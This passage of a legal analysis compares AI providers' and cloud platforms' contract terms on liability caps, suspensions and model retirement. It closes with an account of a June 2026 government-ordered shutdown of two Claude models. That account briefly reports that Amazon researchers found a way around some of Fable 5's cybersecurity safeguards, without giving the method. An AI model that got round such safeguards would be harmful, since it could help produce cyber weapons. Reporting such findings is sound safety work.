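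Anthropic also excludes the cost of substitute services. This is harsh on a customer that has lost a model, since buying a more expensive replacement is the obvious way to limit the damage, and courts often treat the extra cost as a direct loss. As with lost profits, the customer could argue that Anthropic has excluded only consequential substitute costs, but the argument is weak because the clause lists substitute costs as an example of the losses it excludes.

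The caps differ slightly in size. Google counts fees for all its cloud platform services, so a customer's spending on storage also raises its cap. OpenAI counts every payment to OpenAI, which would include ChatGPT seats. Anthropic doesn't specify the date from which to count back its "previous 12 months". If it were the date of the claim, a former customer that waited a year to bring one would have a cap of zero, so an arbitrator would more likely count back from the event that gave rise to the claim.

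In section I.3.b, Anthropic disclaims liability only for a "Service Suspension", which it defines as a suspension on one of the grounds in section I.3.a. If none of those grounds applied, the customer could claim damages for the cutoff, within the limits of section L.3. A valid suspension wouldn't have been a breach in the first place, so the disclaimer would mainly protect Anthropic against other complaints, for example that it had carelessly caused the problem that led to the suspension.

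### A ten-day outage in figures

Suppose a company runs a translation service on a single model and pays a fixed $100,000 at the end of each month. It loses access to the model for ten days of a 30-day month and misses out on $3 million in profit. Availability for the month is 20 days out of 30, or 66.7%.

The table compares a company that has been a customer for at least a year with one that joined a month before the outage and has paid one bill. The credit shown assumes that the outage was a technical failure that counts as downtime, and the caps matter only if the provider has breached the contract.

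| | OpenAI, standard terms | Anthropic, standard terms | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service credit, either customer | None | None | $50,000 |
| Cap after a year | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cap after a month | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Lost profit not recovered, either customer | $3 million | $3 million | $2.95 million after the credit |
| Same, after a year, if the profits count as direct loss | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | No change |
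| Same, after a month, if the profits count as direct loss | $2.9 million | $2.9 million | No change |

On the ordinary reading, the new customer and the old one are in the same position, because the exclusion of lost profits limits both to their direct loss. That loss is a third of a month's fee, or $33,333, well below either cap. The cap can matter only if the customer recovers lost profits despite the exclusion.

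A customer that pays by usage would have a smaller bill for the month because it couldn't use the model for ten days. If the bill fell to $66,667, Google's credit would be $33,333. OpenAI would have missed its 99.9% commitment under Scale Tier, but the credit would depend on the customer's own terms.

Bedrock would give the largest credit for a technical failure. It gives a 100% credit when availability falls below 95%, so the company would get $100,000 off future bills. Azure would give $25,000 under the Redress guide's schedule, or $100,000 if the 100% credit exists. There is some reason to expect the lower figure for customers who pay by usage, because Microsoft calculates their credits over the 30 days that end on the first day of the incident. If it measures availability over the same period, that period includes only one day of the outage, and availability is 96.7%.

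If the company had joined a month earlier but hadn't yet paid its first bill, its cap would be zero, because all three caps depend on what the customer has already paid. Google sets a minimum only in Australia, where the cap is at least A$1,000. Under its $5,000 limit for free services, a user who pays nothing could in theory recover more than a business waiting for its first invoice.

If the provider withdrew the model on purpose, the credits would probably disappear and the rest of the table would stay the same. Even a wrongful withdrawal would therefore be fairly cheap for the provider. If it cut off a thousand established customers like this one, its liability caps would total $1.2 billion, but the direct losses would be about $33 million, plus any other direct costs the customers could prove. The customers would bear the $3 billion in lost profits.

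### Whether a deliberate shutdown escapes OpenAI's cap

OpenAI's exception for "willful misconduct" gives the customer its best chance of recovering its $3 million, because the exception lifts both the exclusion of lost profits and the liability cap. If OpenAI had promised the model in a signed order form and then switched it off, knowing that no clause allowed this, the shutdown would be deliberate. But the agreement doesn't define willful misconduct, and a deliberate breach of contract isn't always misconduct.

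New York's highest court considered a similar clause in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). A software supplier had abandoned a contract it found unprofitable. The contract limited the supplier's liability except for "willful acts". The court held that this exception applied only if the supplier intended to harm the customer, and that a deliberate breach out of economic self-interest wasn't enough. A Californian arbitrator wouldn't have to follow this decision, but its reasoning fits OpenAI's clause well. Companies often break contracts on purpose because performing them costs too much, and if every such breach were misconduct, the cap would not apply in many of the cases it was written for. A provider that acted to protect the public would have a better motive than the supplier had.

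European customers may have a stronger argument, because Irish law governs their contracts and Irish courts often look to English decisions. In *De Beers v Atos Origin* (2010), the English High Court described wilful misconduct as knowingly and intentionally breaching a duty, or not caring whether one does so. That test depends on what OpenAI knew, so a good motive wouldn't be a defence.

Even then, OpenAI could reply that it honestly believed section 2.3 allowed the withdrawal. Its right to update the services is vaguely worded, which makes a sincere belief in a broad reading more plausible. An internal legal opinion from before the shutdown would be useful evidence of that belief, but an email in which a manager admitted that OpenAI had no right to make the withdrawal would be very damaging.

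The customer could also complain about the model's release rather than its withdrawal. California courts define gross negligence as a failure to use even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. If OpenAI released a model without testing for a well-known danger and had to withdraw it a month later, the customer could argue that gross negligence caused its loss. Ordinary mistakes in testing wouldn't meet that standard. Neither Anthropic's terms nor Google's contain an express exception for gross negligence.

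### What Californian courts enforce

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury to another's person or property, or violation of law. It applies whatever the contract provides, so it could override the liability limits in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's terms.

In April 2025, the California Supreme Court widened the effect of section 1668 by holding, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that a party can't limit the damages for its own willful injury to another any more than it can exclude them. New England sold barbecue sauce made by VanLaw to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. It alleged that VanLaw had copied the sauce and offered to supply Trader Joe's directly. New England's contract with VanLaw excluded lost profits, and the court rejected VanLaw's argument that section 1668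 didn't apply because the contract limited its liability without removing it completely.

The same decision also creates the main obstacle for a customer that has lost a model. The court held that section 1668 doesn't stop parties from limiting their liability for breach of contract unless the breach also violates an independent legal duty, such as the duty not to commit fraud. OpenAI has no general duty to keep supplying a model. If its only wrong was to break a promise in an order form, the limits would probably hold even if it broke the promise on purpose.

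The result could be different if the provider had deceived the customer. Suppose it sold a two-year commitment to a model it had already decided to withdraw, with no intention of keeping the promise. California law treats that as fraud, and the provider couldn't rely on its liability cap. Hiding a known danger to win a contract might have the same effect. Section 1668 would be unlikely to invalidate the cap if the provider learned of the danger later and acted on it openly.

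In contracts between businesses, California courts otherwise tend to enforce limits on liability unless they are unconscionable, which roughly means that one party imposed an unfairly lopsided term on another that had little choice. A solo developer who clicked to accept the terms would have a better chance with this argument than a bank would. But caps of twelve months' fees are common in software contracts, which makes it hard to argue that they are unconscionable.

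The implied duty of good faith gives customers limited protection. It restricts how a provider uses its discretion, so a provider that cited safety when it only wanted to free chips for a newer model could be in breach. But the duty can't override an express right, and a breach normally leads to ordinary contract damages, which would still be subject to the cap and the exclusion of lost profits.

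### British and European limits

In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business limit its liability in its standard terms only if the limit is reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of the Act's effect by choosing Irish law for British customers. The Act would protect a British business only if the provider had imposed Irish law wholly or mainly to evade it, which is hard to prove when the provider uses the same law for the rest of Europe. Irish law gives businesses more freedom to limit their liability to each other.

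The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, invalidates some unfair terms that one business imposes on another, including terms that exclude or limit liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. But the rule covers terms about data, and losing a model isn't in itself a breach of a data obligation. A customer that lost its stored conversations along with the model would have a better case. Google Cloud added a section on the Data Act to its service-specific terms on September 9, 2025.

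### Bringing a claim, or getting the model back

Withdrawing a service from every customer could lead to thousands of similar claims, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers can't combine them in a class action. Both companies require arbitration after a period for informal resolution, which is 60 days for OpenAI and 45 for Anthropic. OpenAI makes whoever starts a case pay all the filing fees, so a developer who had lost a few hundred dollars would have little reason to file. However, if 25 or more OpenAI customers with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch.

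Google's American customers can go to court in Santa Clara County instead, and its terms have no class action waiver for them.

Some customers would rather have access to a model restored than receive damages. A court can sometimes order a party to perform its contract, usually when damages would be inadequate, and a low liability cap can help the customer show that they would be. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal upheld an order that kept an online marketplace contract in force during a dispute, partly because the contract limited the customer's recoverable damages. A strict cap could therefore make a court more likely to order a provider to restore access.

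OpenAI's customers would find it hard to get an order restoring access quickly. OpenAI's terms let either side ask a court for an injunction to stop misuse of its services or infringement, but not to restore access, so the customer would have to ask an arbitrator. Anthropic's and Google's terms leave both sides free to seek a court order. A judge would still weigh the harm to other people, and would be unlikely to make a provider run a model because of one customer's lost sales if the provider had credible evidence that the model was dangerous.

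## Models sold through the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds

A developer that wants to withdraw a model from everyone also has to remove it from the cloud platforms, where another company often runs the servers. Buying through a cloud lets a second company cut off the retailer's support desk and changes how long the retailer can expect its model to remain available.

The table shows the main routes. Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure where customers choose and use AI models.

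| Route | Seller | Do the developer's terms bind the customer? | Who runs the model | Who can switch it off directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Apparently not | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Microsoft by closing the route |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Probably AWS | Unclear | AWS | AWS |
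| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | Yes | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, with AWS handling the bill | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic, or AWS by closing the route |
| Gemini on Google's Agent Platform | Google | Google is the developer | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform | Anthropic, under its 2024 terms | Yes, under its 2024 terms | Google | Google |

### Who sells a model and who runs it

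Microsoft treats OpenAI's models on Azure as its own products and runs them itself, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI therefore can't switch off the models itself. The customer's contract is with Microsoft, and OpenAI's Services Agreement presumably doesn't apply. One engineer quoted by InfoQ found that compliance departments at German companies approve this arrangement much more easily than the one for Claude.

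Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Anthropic remains the seller of Claude in Foundry, although the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill. Customers can have Claude hosted on Azure's infrastructure or on Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the service in both cases and offers its Fable and Mythos models only on its own infrastructure. Microsoft names Anthropic as the company responsible for the SLA.

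An answer on Microsoft's support forum describes a "shared contractual model" in which Anthropic's terms cover prompts and outputs, Microsoft's cover the platform, and agreements between the two companies may add provisions that aren't public. In Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft has instead made Anthropic a subprocessor (a subcontractor that handles customer data) and is withdrawing the option to use Claude there under Anthropic's separate terms.

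A customer that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock has two contracts, one with AWS and one with Anthropic. Section 50.12 of the AWS service terms classifies other developers' models as "Third-Party Content", and customers accept the developer's terms by using the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as Claude's seller and reproduces Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers, which are dated August 18, 2025 and follow its standard Commercial Terms almost section for section.

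OpenAI's frontier models reached Bedrock a month after the company revised its deal with Microsoft, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). They run on Bedrock's own inference engine, which generates their answers. AWS lists itself as the seller of OpenAI's models, but the specific terms in that list cover only the open-weight gpt-oss family, so they don't make clear whether OpenAI's standard terms bind a customer that uses GPT-6 Astra.

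AWS also offers Claude Platform on AWS, and according to ConductAtlas it added terms for the product in May 2026. Anthropic processes the requests outside AWS, and its standard Commercial Terms apply. Under section 50.16 of its service terms, AWS may discontinue the product "at any time", with prior notice where practicable.

Google develops and runs Gemini, so its customers deal with one company. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally bar customers from using preview AI products commercially, but they exempt a list of models on the Agent Platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The retailer could therefore run its support desk on a preview that Google can withdraw without the 12 months' notice it promises for finished products.

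### Suspending a customer

Both AWS and Anthropic can suspend a retailer that uses Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's grounds are the same as in its standard terms. The AWS grounds are in section 4.1 of its customer agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated on June 1, 2026. AWS can suspend any part of a customer's access immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party" or could expose AWS or a third party to liability.

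Like OpenAI's Security Emergency, these grounds depend on how the customer or its users use the service, but AWS doesn't have to keep the suspension narrow or show that it is necessary. If a model would explain how to make a toxic gas, AWS could argue that any public chat window using it might expose AWS or Anthropic to a lawsuit. That argument would be much weaker against a company that used the model only to sort its own invoices.

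If the problem can't be remedied, section 5.2 lets AWS terminate the agreement immediately. This would be a drastic way to remove one model, because it would also end the retailer's other AWS services.

Anthropic doesn't run Claude on Bedrock, so it depends partly on AWS to find customers who break its rules. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated checks may look for violations of the model developer's terms as well as AWS's own. The service terms also let AWS tell a developer how a customer uses the developer's model, as long as AWS doesn't share the customer's content.

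Microsoft seems to have narrower rights. An undated copy of the Microsoft Cloud Agreement hosted by the reseller Summit 7 lets Microsoft suspend a service while the customer is violating its acceptable use policy or failing to respond to an infringement claim. Unless Microsoft has since changed this wording, it can't use the clause against a customer that has done neither, and would have to retire a dangerous model to stop that customer using it. Google's suspension clause is broader because it lets Google act to protect its services or other customers.

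### Removing another developer's model

AWS has an unusually clear exception for emergencies. Section 1.5 of its customer agreement lets it discontinue any service, but it must give 12 months' notice before discontinuing "a material functionality" that a customer is using. It doesn't owe that notice if the discontinuation is necessary to:

- "address an emergency, or risk of harm to the Services or AWS";
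- respond to intellectual property claims or the loss of a licence;
- comply with the law.

AWS must still give as much notice as is reasonably practicable. The agreement doesn't define "emergency", and the comma after the word suggests that the emergency doesn't have to threaten AWS itself. On that reading, a model that endangered the public could qualify. A customer would reply that the words "to the Services or AWS" limit the whole phrase. The first reading seems better, because an emergency that threatened only AWS would already be a "risk of harm" to AWS.

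AWS may not need the exception, because it apparently doesn't consider a single model to be a material functionality of Bedrock, which would require a year's notice to remove. It gave six months' notice, from March 30 to September 30, 2026, before retiring Nova Canvas, one of Amazon's own image models. A customer that relied on one model could still dispute that reading.

AWS can also terminate a customer's agreement immediately if AWS's relationship with a technology partner ends, or if the partner requires AWS to change how it provides the technology. An instruction from Anthropic to stop offering a model might count as such a requirement. But here too, AWS would be ending the customer's agreement for its whole cloud platform.

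Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, AWS can change its main agreement immediately by posting new terms, which customers accept by continuing to use the services. AWS could therefore try to add a right to withdraw dangerous models on the day it needed one. A court might hesitate to enforce the change against a customer that had no chance to read it, particularly if the customer's software was sending requests automatically.

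Microsoft makes a similar promise in its Product Terms, which require 12 months' notice before it discontinues an Azure service or removes a material feature, except for "security, legal or system performance considerations". Microsoft also reserves the right, on its lifecycle page for Foundry models, to "an emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has compliance or security issues.

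This wording fits a dangerous model better than most suspension clauses do, because it can apply when the fault lies in the model rather than in the customer's conduct. But it doesn't mention safety, so a model that gave bad medical advice might not count as having a security issue, though one that leaked other customers' data clearly would. Microsoft also refers customers to its Azure terms for the details, so the lifecycle page may not create a separate right. The page covers partners' models as well as those Microsoft sells directly, which suggests that Microsoft could retire Claude in Foundry even if Anthropic wanted to keep it running.

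Google's notice obligations are less clear for customers who use other developers' models. Google Cloud added a section on third-party models to its service-specific terms in February 2024, and by May it was calling the section "Separate Offerings and Customer Models" in its change summary. If Claude counts as a separate offering rather than one of Google's services, the 12-month promise may not cover it.

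Stability AI, which makes image generators, includes an emergency power in its own terms for Bedrock customers. The terms, dated April 29, 2024, allow it to suspend, terminate or change its services without notice if needed "to address or prevent an emergency". Anthropic's Bedrock terms contain no such wording.

### Retirement schedules

Cloud providers often retire a model on a different date than its developer does. AWS applies one policy to models it launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026 and another to later ones. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a model launched before that date stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months, and customers get at least six months' notice of its retirement. The developer decides when that notice period begins and can raise the price for the last three months or more.

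For newer models, AWS gives the notice period on each model's information page, or model card. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most of these models have a six-month notice period and the others have 45 days. Once the period begins, new customers can't start using the model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity.

Microsoft normally sets a generally available model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead. It closes the model to new customers after 12 months and emails existing customers at least 60 days before retirement. Since customers can look up the date from the start, Microsoft could argue that it has given more notice than its Product Terms require. That argument is strong against a customer that has used the model since launch, but a customer that started 11 months after launch would have only seven months' notice.

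The table compares some of the clouds' schedules with the developers' own.

| Model | Developer's own service | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days' notice | Bedrock: six months, ending April 8, 2027; Foundry: Anthropic's schedule |
| GPT-4.1 | Shutdown on January 14, 2027 | Azure: fine-tuned versions can run until October 14, 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least six months' notice, unless safety or compliance requires less | Bedrock: no retirement before September 8, 2027, and at least six months' notice |
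| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same as GPT-6 Astra | Bedrock: OpenAI's own notice period and exceptions |

A model can therefore stay available after its developer's retirement date. Under Microsoft's schedule, which seems to date from mid-2026, existing customers can train new fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027, three months after OpenAI shuts the model down on its own API. This helps customers who need more time, but in an emergency OpenAI would have to make sure that Microsoft also stopped running those versions.

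AWS's retirement schedules differ for the two newer OpenAI models on Bedrock. AWS applies OpenAI's exception for safety or compliance to GPT-6.1 Sol, so a faster withdrawal would fit the published schedule. AWS's model card for the other, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an earliest retirement date with no safety exception.

AWS could probably still withdraw GPT-6 Astra sooner. Section 11.2 of the customer agreement gives that agreement precedence over other AWS policies, except the service terms, so AWS's right to discontinue services should prevail over the card. Including OpenAI's exception for both models would have been simpler.

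AWS promises at least six months' notice before it retires a model on Bedrock. In October 2026, however, it gave customers in some regions, including London and São Paulo, 31 to 43 days' notice before it retired certain older Claude models. AWS gives both figures on the same page without explaining the difference. Bedrock customers usually get more notice than Anthropic's own API customers, but they can't rely on six months in every region.

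Microsoft has also promised not to alter a generally available model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it would have to release a new version to fix a dangerous model through further training. When Microsoft retires a model, it normally moves customers on standard deployments to a replacement automatically. Customers who reserved capacity have to switch to a replacement themselves, as do all customers on Amazon Bedrock.

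### What is public about the developers' deals with the clouds

The contract between a cloud provider and a model developer determines whether the provider must remove a model when the developer asks. These contracts are mostly private.

The best-known agreement is between Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its April 27, 2026 version, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to the intellectual property behind OpenAI's models through 2032, SiliconANGLE reported. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, but they launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft will keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

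The licence matters most when OpenAI wants to withdraw a model, because Microsoft may have its own right to keep running any model the licence covers. The published account includes no right for OpenAI to recall a model and no deadline for Microsoft to act. The full contract may well deal with both, since either company could be sued over a dangerous model.

In its old terms for customers on Google's cloud, dated March 19, 2024, Anthropic (2024) acknowledged that Google hosted and managed the platform, then called Vertex AI. Customers paid Google, and Anthropic received data about their usage but not their prompts or Claude's answers.

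Anthropic couldn't cut off a customer itself, so section H.3 provided that it "may require that Google suspend" the customer's access, on nearly the same grounds as in Anthropic's current standard terms. Anthropic probably had some right against Google in their private agreement, or it wouldn't have told customers this. But the clause covered suspending individual customers, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic could make Google remove a model from everyone.

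It is unclear what has replaced the 2024 terms, but Anthropic's Bedrock terms of August 2025 may be a guide, since they mostly repeat its standard terms. Under them, Anthropic itself "may suspend Customer's access", although AWS runs the model. Anthropic probably relies on AWS to carry out a suspension, but the Bedrock terms, unlike the 2024 terms, don't specify how.

### Withdrawing a Claude model from Bedrock

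Suppose Anthropic decides one morning that a Claude model is too dangerous to run. The retailer's support desk uses that model through Bedrock.

Anthropic can immediately switch the model off wherever it runs the service itself, including its own API, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS. The support desk still works because it uses a copy of the model that AWS runs. Anthropic has to ask AWS and Google to stop running their copies.

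AWS then has to decide whether to comply and how quickly. It might want evidence of the danger before cutting off thousands of its own customers. Refusing would be a breach if its agreement with Anthropic requires immediate removal, but the public terms don't show whether it does. They also don't specify who decides if the companies disagree about the risk, or who pays if customers sue.

While AWS decides, Anthropic can do little under its own contract with the retailer. It could end that contract on 30 days' notice. It could also suspend the retailer if it had grounds, but AWS would still have to block the requests. Asking the retailer to stop using the model might be faster.

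If AWS agrees, its contract with the retailer must allow it to remove the model. It can rely on its general right to discontinue services and, if the 12-month promise applies, on the exception for emergencies. It must warn the retailer as early as is reasonably practicable, which might mean an email a few minutes before the shutdown. AWS then removes the model, and the support desk's requests fail until the retailer's developers switch to another model.

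Some customers may have private arrangements with Anthropic to keep using a model on Bedrock after its normal retirement. AWS allows for these in its lifecycle policy, so Anthropic and AWS would have to end them separately.

The retailer would probably recover very little from either company. Anthropic's Bedrock terms don't promise that any particular model will remain available. In section 9.1, AWS excludes liability for the "unavailability of the Services", apart from any service credits, which is a more direct exclusion than any in the three developers' standard terms. AWS would therefore owe little in damages for breaking a promise about a retirement date, which makes it easier for AWS to agree to Anthropic's request.

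Reserved capacity could cause a more awkward dispute. Under section 50.12.3 of the service terms, AWS charges customers for the whole period they reserved, even if they end their agreement early. The section doesn't cover cases where AWS removes the model before that period ends. AWS would find it hard to justify charging for capacity the customer couldn't use, so it would probably cancel the charge or move the reservation to another model.

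A general spending commitment is less of a problem, because a customer that loses its model can spend the rest of the commitment on storage, servers or other models. InfoQ reports that customers can count their use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock towards their AWS commitments, and Tech Wire Asia describes a similar arrangement for Claude on Azure.

A cloud provider might want to withdraw a model that its developer considers safe. AWS's public customer terms don't require Anthropic's agreement before AWS removes Claude from Bedrock. But an affected customer could open an account with Anthropic and use the same model again the same day.

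## Legal-compliance clauses and the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer on every platform. It did so because of a US government order, and it publicly disagreed with the government's reasons. The shutdown shows how a provider's contracts work when a model is withdrawn within hours, but it mainly tests the legal-compliance clauses, because Anthropic didn't consider the models too dangerous to run.

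### How certain a provider has to be about the law

The table compares OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's terms as of November 23, 2026 and the 2025 version of Google Cloud's terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | OpenAI "is required to do so by law" (8.2(a)) | Reasonable belief that the law prohibits providing the services to the customer (I.3.a) | Reasonable belief that the law requires immediate suspension (4.2(c)) |
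| Immediate termination | No right to | Same belief, on notice (I.2.c) | Reasonable belief that continuing to provide a service would break the law (8.5) |
| Force majeure | Names "governmental action" (16.9) | Apparently no clause | General wording, with no mention of government action (14.5) |

ConductAtlas recorded the same wording for Anthropic's suspension grounds about a month before the shutdown, so the November text is a fair guide to what customers had agreed to in June.

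Anthropic's and Google's legal-compliance clauses allow for reasonable mistakes about the law, but OpenAI's doesn't. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses on broken rules differ in the same way.

The difference could matter when a provider obeys an order that a court later strikes down. Anthropic would only have to show that its belief was reasonable at the time. An OpenAI customer could argue that an invalid order never required anything, and OpenAI would have to rebut that argument. The customer would probably lose, since a company that ignores an order in force risks penalties even if a court later strikes the order down.

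The clauses also set slightly different conditions for suspension. Google's and OpenAI's apply when the law requires the suspension, while Anthropic's applies when the law prohibits serving that customer. These conditions usually lead to the same result, but they may not if an order forbids serving only some people and the provider can't tell who they are. The provider might then have to cut off everyone to comply, even though the law doesn't prohibit serving most of them.

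Anthropic and Google can also end the contract immediately, without the usual 30 days' notice. OpenAI can't, so if the law permanently banned a service, OpenAI would have to keep the customer suspended until the contract expired.

### Force majeure

A force majeure clause excuses a party that fails to perform because of events outside its control. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that American law recognises this defence only where the contract provides for it. Without such a clause, a party has to rely on other doctrines, such as impossibility or impracticability.

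OpenAI's clause would plainly cover a government order. Google's covers circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control, such as natural disasters and war. Google would probably win if a customer argued that a regulator's letter is a different kind of event, because the examples don't limit the general words.

In Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem*, California attorney Sergei Tokmakov advised vendors to list government action expressly, because in the June shutdown it was "the difference between an excused suspension and a breach claim". That seems too strong for Anthropic's standard terms, which apparently have no force majeure clause but do expressly allow Anthropic to suspend service for legal reasons and disclaim liability for doing so. California's Civil Code also excuses a party to the extent that the law prevents it from performing.

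OpenAI's clause has an exception for payment obligations, so if a government order cut off the retailer's access for three weeks, the retailer would still owe its minimum commitment, and OpenAI would still owe any refund that another clause required. Tokmakov recommends giving customers a right to leave with a prorated refund once a service has been unavailable for a stated number of days, whatever the cause. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers this right in its standard terms.

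### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites reports that officials were worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

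The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it as enabling a cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It later reported that every model it tested could match the most serious result.

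The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties for breaking it.

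Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers "to ensure compliance" and left its other models running.

IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Anthropic posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m., three and a half hours after the letter. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours After Becoming* (2026) repeats a claim from a source familiar with Anthropic that the company had only 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Both can be true if Anthropic cut off access within the 90 minutes and posted the notice later.

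When time is this short, a post on a status page probably satisfies Anthropic's duty to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, because section M.2 lets Anthropic post electronic communications on its website. Ending the contracts under section I.2.c would have been slower, because each customer has to receive the notice.

### Running requests and the clouds

Public accounts of what happened to customers' software give little detail and differ somewhat. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions began to fail while new requests quietly went to another model. Tech Jacks Solutions describes API calls that returned errors. The two accounts may describe different products, since an app can choose a substitute model for its users, while an API request usually fails if the model it names is unavailable. If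 the retailer's support desk had requested Fable 5 by name, its developers would have had to replace it with another model's name, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

Amazon Web Services announced at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported the same request. Anthropic later listed Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the platforms where it still had to restore access, so those platforms must have lost the models too.

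The June shutdown showed that a cloud company can remove a developer's model for everyone on a Friday night, about four hours after the developer learns that the model must be withdrawn. It's less clear how quickly AWS would act if Anthropic asked it to withdraw a model on safety grounds alone. In June, AWS could tell its customers that a government order had prompted the request. The order was addressed to Anthropic, but US export rules also forbid other companies from knowingly helping with a prohibited export, so AWS had its own legal reason to comply.

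AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5*, gives an end-of-life date no sooner than June 9, 2027, after at least six months' notice. A temporary suspension isn't an end of life, so AWS didn't strictly depart from the card, but customers who had planned around that date still lost the model after three days.

### Refunds and the lawsuit

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering prorated refunds to people who had upgraded to its Pro, Max or Team plans between June 9 and 14, if they cancelled by June 20. These plans are subscriptions to Anthropic's apps. There is no comparable public report of credits for API or large enterprise customers, and Anthropic's standard terms wouldn't have required any, though customers who paid by usage didn't pay for a model they couldn't use.

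In the best-documented legal dispute, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in a federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company depended on Anthropic's models and that some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set aside the order.

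MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not a party to the case, even though Legion asserted a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion may have had good reason not to sue Anthropic. Under the standard terms, it would have had to arbitrate, overcome Anthropic's disclaimer for suspensions and deal with the exclusion of lost profits. Legion also wanted the model back, and only the government could lift the order.

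Legion wrote in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" to restrict its access and had complied under threat of enforcement, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The statement made sense in a case against the government, which might otherwise have blamed Anthropic for cutting off too many people. Legion would have found it awkward to argue the opposite in a later claim against Anthropic.

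Legion dropped its case after access returned, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, noted the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### How access returned

The government relaxed the order for Mythos 5 first. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide the model without a licence to organisations named in an annex, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

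Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the new letter said a licence was "no longer required" and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1. A test in Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Amazon Bedrock customers could also use it that day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for just over 18 days.

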